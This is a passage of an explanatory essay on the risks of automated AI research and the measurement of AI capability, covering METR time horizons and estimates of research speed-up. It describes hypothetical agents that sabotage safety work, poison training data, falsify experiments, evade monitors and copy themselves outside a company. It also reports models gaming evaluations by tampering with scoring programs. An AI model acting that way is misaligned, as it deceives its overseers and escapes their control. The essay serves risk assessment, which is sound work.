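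Barnes's remark applies more to the speed of research than to the decision to let AI systems do it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, lists several dangers that don't require fast progress. Once AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering, agents with unintended goals could sabotage its safety work. They could plant harmful material in the data that trains the next model or falsify a safety experiment. If the company used them to check another model, they could fail to report its bad behaviour.

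The agents could also use the company's chips for their own projects, such as research into evading the systems that monitor them. They could hide malicious software on the company's development servers, where staff would find it harder to notice. A rogue employee could cause similar harm by directing agents that had no bad goals themselves. The company would face all of these risks even if its progress were slowing.

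The workshop paper treats the risks from speed separately. Its authors worry most about an AI system that could develop catastrophic abilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By "catastrophic" they mean enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They also say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If both figures are right, a government that began preparing only once such a system existed would finish more than a year too late.

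Governments might not know when to act. When the paper appeared in 2025, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before companies released them, and had no way to track models that companies used internally. An automated laboratory could therefore make a lot of progress before any outside evaluator saw the result. However, the paper describes rapid self-improvement as speculative and says that AI may never reach this level.

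Theft becomes more serious if a model can do AI research. An ordinary stolen model falls behind as its developer produces better ones. But a thief could use a research-capable model to develop its successor, without recruiting the scarce specialists normally needed. A model might also copy itself to computers outside the company and continue improving there. The workshop paper compares such agents to time bombs, because they might become extremely dangerous only after months or years.

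A thief's progress would depend on the same things as the main loop. A criminal group with a few hundred chips could run only a few copies and experiments, and if *r* were below 1, its progress would keep slowing down unless it found more hardware. A state with large data centres would be much better placed. The workshop paper defines "little compute" generously, as anything below 100 times what the leading developers use for training, and almost no thief has that much. The paper also says that the spread of AI may strengthen defences as well as attacks, and that it is unclear which effect would be larger.

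Faster research would carry some dangers even if models were kept secure from theft. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. The company or government with that lead might then become powerful enough to escape the usual checks, and even the prospect of such a lead could provoke an international conflict.

### How long a negative test result lasts

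Automated research also makes earlier test results less reliable. As Barnes argued, a model's failure on a bioweapons test no longer rules out the danger once the model can do the evaluators' work of drawing out its abilities.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies two assumptions that developers often make in a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe. One is that a model which shows no sign of an ability in tests is unlikely to do harm with it. The other is that evaluators will see weaker precursor abilities before the dangerous ones develop.

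Barnett and Thiergart's clearest evidence against relying on a failed test to show that a model lacks an ability comes from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish the least a model can do but not the most.

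People's experience with GPT-4 as a whole was less dramatic. Before its release, Barnes's team forecast how quickly the public would find ways to make it do things the team had thought impossible, and the surprises came at the low end of the forecast. Barnes also said she would be more reassured if a model was trained on examples of a skill that the dangerous task clearly requires and still could not learn it. But she said models usually did learn when given a reasonably large set of examples, so she had no good evidence of an upper limit on what models can do either.

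That experience concerns what people can get out of a model. Suppose that four evaluators spend three months, or about 2,000 hours of work, trying to make a model design a weapon, and fail. A thousand copies of a model as good as the evaluators at this work could do the same amount in two hours. In a week they would do more than 80 times as much, so the evaluators' failure would be poor evidence of what the copies might find. The copies might also train a better model, which the evaluators never tested. Barnett and Thiergart say that a system able to learn new abilities by itself no longer has a fixed set of capabilities to measure.

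Running many copies of an AI helps research most when the copies can check their own results. They can try thousands of ways to break into a computer and keep the ones that work. Without a laboratory, a thousand copies could design many pathogens but would struggle to find out which designs worked. An AI's failure on a test of bioweapons ability should therefore stay informative for longer than its failure on a hacking test. Much of that difference would disappear if the copies could hire a laboratory or simulate the biology accurately.

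Faster progress also makes evaluators less likely to notice precursor abilities in time. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which a dangerous ability develops between scheduled tests. If a developer tests its models every six months and the pace of progress doubles, models advance as much between tests as they used to in a year. In another case, a single improvement produces the precursor and the dangerous ability together, so more frequent testing would give no advance warning. Evaluators may not know which abilities to look for once AI systems do the research and people no longer understand it.

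A developer could partly compensate for faster progress by repeating its tests after a fixed gain in general ability instead of a fixed number of months. The amount of progress between tests would then stay the same, but if progress were twice as fast, evaluators would have half as long for each round. This would not help with a stolen model, because the evaluators would have no access to the versions the thief developed from it.

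## Measuring general autonomy on one scale

Developers who want to retest a model after a fixed gain in general ability need a scale to measure that gain. METR proposed one in March 2024, in an example protocol for testing whether a model could pose risks by acting autonomously. METR has since changed its formula for the scale, but still converts a model's results on many tasks into a number of hours of skilled human work.

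### The 2024 protocol

METR wanted a test that a small team could run in about a month for a few million dollars, and that outsiders could check. It also wanted scores that rose in even steps, so a developer could say how far its model was from a threshold. It sorted its tasks into seven levels. Level 0 tasks take a person one to four minutes, and tasks at each higher level take four times as long as those one level down, up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. Repairing a Linux server is a level 2 task, and replicating a machine-learning paper is a level 4 task. One level 6 task is to find a weakness in a network, write a worm that exploits it, and turn the network into a botnet (a group of hijacked computers under one controller).

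Evaluators work out the model's average success rate at each level. They add up the seven rates to get a total, *L*, and convert it into a horizon in hours, *H*:

*H* = 4ᴸ / 60

A model that always succeeded at levels 0, 1 and 2 and always failed above them would have an *L* of 3. Its horizon would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 minutes, where level 3 begins. Real models fail some easy tasks and pass some hard ones, and the formula lets successes at one level make up for failures at another. Every level counts equally no matter how many tasks it contains, so METR can add tasks without systematically raising or lowering the scores.

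METR illustrated the formula with invented profiles. Two of them, which one might call steady and uneven, have these success rates:

| Level | Human working time | Steady profile | Uneven profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 16–64 hours (week-long) | 0% | 30% |
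| 6 | 64–256 hours (month-long) | 0% | 20% |

For the steady profile, *L* is 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34. Four to the power of 3.34 is about 103 minutes, or 1.7 hours. For the uneven profile, *L* is 3.7, which gives 169 minutes, or 2.8 hours.

The two scores are only about an hour apart, but the models behind them would be very different. A thief who stole the steady model could not expect it to complete a month-long project. The uneven model would complete one such project in five, and that project might be the botnet. Yet it would also fail three in ten of the tasks that take a person about ten minutes, which is odd for a model that can complete a month's work. Perhaps it had memorised the solutions to some long tasks, or perhaps the short tasks it failed were faulty. METR says evaluators should treat the uneven profile as a red flag and assume that its overall score is misleading.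 The protocol also had only one or two tasks for "the last two levels", which may mean one or two at each level or one or two in total. A 20% success rate there could mean that a model had completed one task once in five attempts.

The formula also treats all improvements alike. A gain of ten percentage points multiplies the horizon by about 1.15, whether the model goes from 60% to 70% on ten-minute tasks or from 0% to 10% on month-long ones. METR accepted that going from 0% to 10% should count for more than going from 70% to 80%, but defended the average by arguing that most of its tasks were routine steps a model would have to perform reliably to gather resources and resist being shut down. A model that succeeds at each step 10% of the time would complete a chain of twelve steps about once in a trillion attempts, unless it could notice its failures and try again. A 10% success rate is much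 more worrying for a task that has to succeed only once, such as designing a weapon, because twenty independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. METR's suite mostly left out such tasks.

### The one-hour bound

METR did not think it could defend a full table of scores and matching safeguards, but it offered one cautious starting point. If a model's horizon was below one hour, METR thought that keeping, using or releasing the model, or building a successor with up to four times its effective compute, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods.

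The 0.1% figure came from an example in which each developer may impose less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its lifetime, so each of its next few models has to stay well below that. METR remarked that most industries tolerate far less risk. The one-hour figure was a judgement, not a calculation, and it covered only dangers from autonomous systems. A chatbot could score well below an hour and still help someone carry out a poisoning.

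Even in 2024, evaluators could not rely on the score alone. Suppose a model's success rates from level 0 to level 6 were 100%, 60%, 40%, 30%, 25%, 20% and 20%. These rates add up to 2.95, which gives a horizon of just under 60 minutes, even though the model completes a fifth of the month-long tasks. METR's protocol includes checks for patterns like this, so the reassurance depended on those checks as much as on the score.

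The bound is no longer useful because the best models are now far above it. In April 2025, METR published a horizon of about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3. METR had changed its formula by then, so the comparison with the 2024 bound is rough, but newer models have such long horizons that the change in formula no longer matters. A score above one hour only removes one reason to believe the risk is below 0.1%. It doesn't show that the risk is higher, and the protocol gives no estimate for longer horizons, such as two or forty hours.

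METR expected this. It said that a developer whose model reached a threshold should often pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. It also saw that the developer would then have a strong incentive to design new tests that produced the result it wanted, and METR called for independent experts to examine those tests.

### From levels to a curve

A year after the protocol, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the measure that made the organisation widely known. METR had found that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to put many steps together.

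METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its results, describes the procedure. METR runs a model six times on each task. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which *P* is one half), and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

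METR can read the horizon for any other success rate off the same curve, and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Those two points imply a *b* of about 0.8. The curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete a little over a quarter of eight-hour tasks and about a tenth of 32-hour tasks, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model is harmless on longer tasks.

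The gap between 50% and 80% matters most for projects made up of several tasks. If a plan needs five successes in a row, a model that succeeds at each task half the time will complete the plan about 3% of the time, while one that succeeds 80% of the time will complete it about 33%. People who worry about long autonomous schemes might therefore prefer a horizon measured at 99% reliability. METR says that measuring one would require many more tasks, and that the tasks would have to be very short. A few broken tasks could then change the result a lot.

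The horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can complete, not how long the system can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A 50% horizon describes the average success rate across tasks of a given difficulty, and the rate on a single task can be very different. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

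The fitted curve assumes that multiplying human time by the same amount always adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This counts against METR's hope for evenly spaced scores, but mostly in a range that the best models have already passed. If horizons doubled at a steady rate across both ranges, the underlying ability would be accelerating, but the horizons would not show it.

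### Longer horizons and fewer tasks to measure them

The values below come from successive versions of METR's test, and METR has revised some of the earlier values, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Model | METR's result | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
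| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The figures for the two Claude Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

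She also warned against taking Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than a year. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

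A model's time horizon is hard to estimate without enough long tasks, because the estimate depends on where the model begins to fail. If a model completes nearly every task up to eight hours long, its success curve crosses 50% at a length that few tasks reach, so a handful of results determine the estimate. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The value for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore best read as a minimum.

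Another weakness is that a model's measured horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Models sometimes pass a task without doing it, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide how to score them. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted its cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, when METR counted it as success. METR did not consider its figures for Sol robust.

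The range is so wide because a few runs on long tasks can move the whole curve. If a model cheats mainly on the longest tasks, counting those runs as successes removes many of the failures that would have shown where its ability ends. It credits the model with work it did not do, but counting the runs as failures assumes that the model could not have done the work honestly, which nobody has tested. A horizon of 11.3 hours also does not reflect the possible danger of the cheating itself, which takes some of the same skills as breaking into other software.

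On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding tasks that would take people much longer than those in the original test. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time that METR had estimated, approximately, in 2025.

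The longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but most of their human completion times are estimates, because timing people is slow and expensive when each attempt takes a week. METR's difficulty figures are therefore least accurate for tasks of the lengths that now matter most.

### Are the tasks like real work?

Software can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, but the results of real projects are rarely so easy to check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that, because of this and other faults, we can learn almost nothing from the measurements about whether AI will soon replace workers or become dangerous. It relies heavily on differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself had listed. In METR's original tasks, models did not have to deal with other agents, seldom had to use a limited resource efficiently, and were seldom penalized much for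 a single mistake. Their surroundings also rarely changed unless they acted. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", and no model in the 2025 study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It has also found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

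The missing features matter even more for loss of control than for employment. An AI system trying to keep copies of itself running against its developer's wishes would face people who changed passwords, closed accounts and searched for it, and one mistake might reveal its location. Few of METR's original tasks include conditions like these. A model with a horizon of one week on those tasks would probably have a much shorter one against people trying to stop it.

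The November measurements include some tasks that a program cannot score, such as designing new evaluations for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models showed signs of improvement on the design task. According to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say yet how quickly models are improving at them.

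Research at AI companies offers a more direct comparison with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates suggest that the agents' 50% horizon in October was perhaps two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours for the best models on METR's new tasks.

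Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% success. He puts the real-work horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's earlier results are 33 and 41 times as long. These estimates use a rule of thumb to convert scores on a general capability index into horizons, rather than measuring the same models directly. Still, the companies' data make it hard to believe that a model with a one-week horizon can reliably do a week of a researcher's work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch tested met the standard it expects of an employee.

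### Whose hours?

Part of that gap may come from the people METR used to time its tasks. Witkin examined HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in the original test. METR had about three successful human attempts for each of those tasks, mostly from engineers found through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest, and Witkin argues that most of them would still have earned more by working slowly. When METR timed people on some problems from its own software, the engineers who maintained that software were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders.

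METR acknowledges that its task times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, and recommends comparing the horizon with the work of a new employee or a freelance contractor. OpenAI's researchers presumably know their own projects well, so a difference of 5 to 18 times could account for much of the gap at 50% success. For a warning about autonomous AI, the newcomer may be the better comparison, because a model that breaks into a company's network has to navigate an unfamiliar system.

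METR has also argued that its trend would still be informative if every horizon were ten times too long. A constant tenfold error would delay any given horizon by about 3.3 doublings, which is almost two years if horizons double every seven months and one year if they double every 3.6 months. Witkin replies that the error may not be constant, because knowledge of a project could save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose METR records an increase from 1 hour to 16 hours, but the same tasks would take an experienced insider 30 minutes and 2 hours. The horizon has then doubled four times by METR's measure but only twice by the insider's, so the true doubling time is twice as long as METR's.

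Memorised answers could also distort the results. About a third of HCAST tasks had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin could trace 35 of METR's families of similar tasks, and 21 had public solutions or public tasks. METR calculates its confidence intervals by varying which tasks it includes, so they do not account for such errors or for the uncertainty in human times.

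These are good reasons to distrust any particular horizon and to be cautious about the exact doubling time, but they don't justify Witkin's advice to abandon the measurements. When METR (2026) recalculated its estimates with more tasks and new testing software, most stayed within the earlier confidence intervals, although the trend changed somewhat. The rise in horizons from about an hour and a half to about a week is also too large for slow contractors alone to explain. The human times for a fixed set of tasks are the same for every model, so a model that completes longer tasks in the set than its predecessor has improved at something, even if the hours are wrong.

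A narrower objection is that nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so it is risky to infer one kind of ability from another.

### Does publishing the results speed up AI?

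Some people who want AI to develop more slowly object to publishing the horizons because they think METR's warning could help bring about the danger it describes. A single rising line is easy for investors to understand and can persuade them to put more money into agents that work for longer. Developers can also adopt the trend as a schedule, much as chip companies did with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Each chip company followed that schedule because it expected its competitors to keep up.

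METR's first graph cannot have caused the growth it showed, since it covered models from 2019 to early 2025 and came out in March 2025. Horizons have grown faster since then, as the objection would predict. But over the same period, developers also spent much more on computing power and made heavy use of reinforcement learning, a training method that works especially well when software can check the answers. They had commercial reasons to do both. The graph's effect may be small, and nobody has separated it from these other causes.

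Keeping the test tasks secret reduces one part of the problem, because developers cannot train directly on tasks they have not seen. METR keeps many of its tasks private, although a developer can write similar ones. Keeping the results secret would have a bigger drawback, because outsiders could not check whether a developer had kept a promise to act at a certain score. Allowing that check was one purpose of the 2024 protocol.

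The benefit of publishing horizons depends on somebody using them to decide on safeguards. METR publishes a model's horizon only after the developer has released the model, and often some time later, because a test takes at least one or two weeks. The result can still influence what the developer does with its next model, but with horizons doubling in less than four months, that model may already be in training.

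## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Evaluators try to measure research speed-up separately from a model's time horizon, because the time horizon does not show how much faster a developer's research is going. Even a model that fails at every task longer than an hour could save each researcher half the morning. Some of the evaluators' disagreements about speed-up come from giving similar names to different quantities.

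Suppose an AI assistant lets a researcher write code four times as fast, and she used to spend half her time coding. Work that took her eight hours now takes five, so her uplift is 1.6. Because she still has to wait for experiments, her laboratory's overall speed-up might be only 1.3. These numbers compare work done with AI to work done without it. The acceleration factor instead compares progress now with progress in an earlier period. It includes every cause of a change in pace, such as new staff or extra chips, but leaves out the help AI was already giving then.

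Faster progress shortens the warning time whatever its cause, but knowing the cause helps predict later progress. A speed-up from a burst of hiring stops growing when the hiring ends, while one from AI may keep growing as the AI improves.

### Tests of research tasks

The least direct method is to give a model a research task, such as making a training program run faster, and compare its result with an expert's. This measures whether the model can do the task, but not how often a laboratory needs such work or how much time people spend deciding what to try next.

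Low scores can still be reassuring, since a model that fails at most research tasks is unlikely to be running a laboratory, but high scores are harder to interpret. By August 2026 Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its models scored so near the top that a better model could hardly score higher, and a saturated test can't distinguish a model that speeds up research by 20% from one that triples its pace. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with noticeably less conviction, in the blog post's interpretation.

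### Asking the staff

Some estimates come from asking people how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked the same question about several dates. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Their estimate for March 2026 was 2 times, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

Their answers were broadly consistent with one another, but consistent answers can still be wrong. In METR's early 2025 controlled study, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group in the 2026 survey, and METR suspects they had that result in mind. METR also reviewed some of the respondents' public work and thought the highest estimates were probably overstated.

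Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. *wunan's shortform* relays a comment about an earlier survey in which the company's heaviest users of AI reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, so a few people must have given very high answers. The median in a March 2026 survey was 4. By October, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

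The October figures came from informal Slack polls and from interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not carry over to a whole company. The question also becomes harder to answer as people's work changes. A researcher who now has agents build a web page for every experiment would never have built those pages by hand. If she counts the weeks they would have taken her, she may truthfully report an enormous speed-up on work that was worth very little.

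METR and Anthropic disagreed over survey evidence in the spring of 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It objected to the size of the staff survey, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

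METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what had happened since Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that none of this applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had already announced.

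METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked a more basic point, that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. If AI doubled a laboratory's pace while every researcher stayed in charge, the company would have half as long to prepare for whatever came next. A survey that found no model able to replace a researcher would not rule this out. METR recommended that Anthropic report other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

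### Counting code

AI developers already track how much code their staff produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies for a researcher's total output. His note of July 2026 gives his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. In his simplest model, *M* is the factor by which code output has grown, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and *U* is their overall uplift:

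*U* = *M*ᵝ

If they spent half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, *U* would be the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If AI also made the rest of their work 1.3 times as productive, *U* would be about 3.2.

The simple model fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and writing. Kwa therefore varied this property, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Extra code is of little use without more of the other work when the elasticity is low, but can largely replace that work when it is high.

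| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row because the eightfold increase in code is already known. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers cut back on coding, so AI must have made each remaining hour extremely productive for output to grow eightfold. That frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour accounts for the same growth. When Kwa assumed that AI helps less with the most important code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

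These results assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 study, programmers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure, which reduces the eightfold increase in output per person to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Output per person had reached 2.5 times the old level by the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters. Wordier code could explain that later rise only if the newer models were much wordier than earlier ones, and from what he has heard they are not.

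Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks. People may write such programs because AI makes it easy, or because it is fun. After allowing for all this, he estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

An uplift of 2.5 for researchers speeds up the laboratory's research by less than 2.5 times. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and computing power raised to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress while its engineers reported being several times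 as productive. Even if the later reports of a 12-fold gain were accurate, the company's research would be only about four times as fast under this rule.

The exponents are guesses, so the conversion is rough. A 2.5-fold uplift would speed up research 1.4-fold if labour had an exponent of 0.4, and 1.9-fold if the exponent were 0.7. Code counts can therefore help narrow estimates of how much more researchers produce, but the effect on progress depends on the bottlenecks.

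### Controlled trials

A controlled trial assigns AI use at random, so beliefs about AI can't distort the comparison in the same way. In February, METR (2026) reported on a new trial of this kind, which began in August 2025. It covered 57 experienced open-source programmers and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. The programmers described each task before METR randomly assigned it to be done with or without AI.

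In the early-2025 trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Ten programmers from that trial also took part in the new one, where their tasks took 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more). Among the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both of the new trial's intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out AI having no effect.

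METR does not think these results show how much AI helps, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without it, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

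Leaving a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly out of a trial can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI and 10% less time with it. He also has one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All eleven take 40 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes him twice as fast. If he withholds the long task from the trial, the measured speedup is only about 1.1 times.

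The remaining data had other problems. One participant did not finish any of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound and is redesigning the study.

A trial is the strongest design for finding out whether AI caused a change, but this one measured how fast open-source programmers completed tasks, which is very different from how fast research progresses at an AI company. The most enthusiastic AI users were also the most likely to drop out, and AI companies employ many such people. A company could solve these problems by ordering a random half of its researchers to work without AI for a month, but no company is likely to give up that much progress for a better estimate.

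### The share of research that AI leads

Another approach is to sort a company's research by who leads it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a model's errors in judging work like its own could affect the result.

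This index comes closer than code counts to measuring automation, but it doesn't measure research speed. A company might complete 100 projects a month, all led by people, and then have AI lead 35 small extra projects that nobody would otherwise have done. AI would then lead 26% of the projects, but the original 100 would be no faster than before.

The share can also understate the effect of AI, because the index leaves out help with work that people still lead. If Claude did 26% of the necessary work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speed-up may instead come from helping people with their work. Anthropic's staff told METR in the autumn that AI was speeding up their research mainly as an assistant, not through fully autonomous work.

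The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Todd found that on this trend Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend might well continue for a while, but companies presumably hand over the easiest work first, so the last tenth could take much longer than the first.

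### The pace of progress itself

The most direct method is to measure how fast a developer's models are improving and compare that with an earlier period. Outsiders can do this with released models, but a developer may use its best models internally for months before anyone else sees them. METR avoided this problem by working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

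Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code counts, internal surveys, and figures for spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with important Anthropic staff. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive subjects out of the interviews and, in a few cases, withheld information that METR wanted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from a small news blog, puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff and says METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

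The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025. It estimated an acceleration factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning that the models gained points almost twice as fast after that date.

Anthropic reported a factor of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Thezvi concedes that, based on released models alone, someone could reasonably have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that harder to argue, although the estimate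 still depends heavily on a handful of recent models.

METR also made a broader judgement based on the interviews and other data. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the METR team. If a danger was two years away at the old pace, it would be about 18 months away with a factor of 1.3 and eight months away with a factor of 3.

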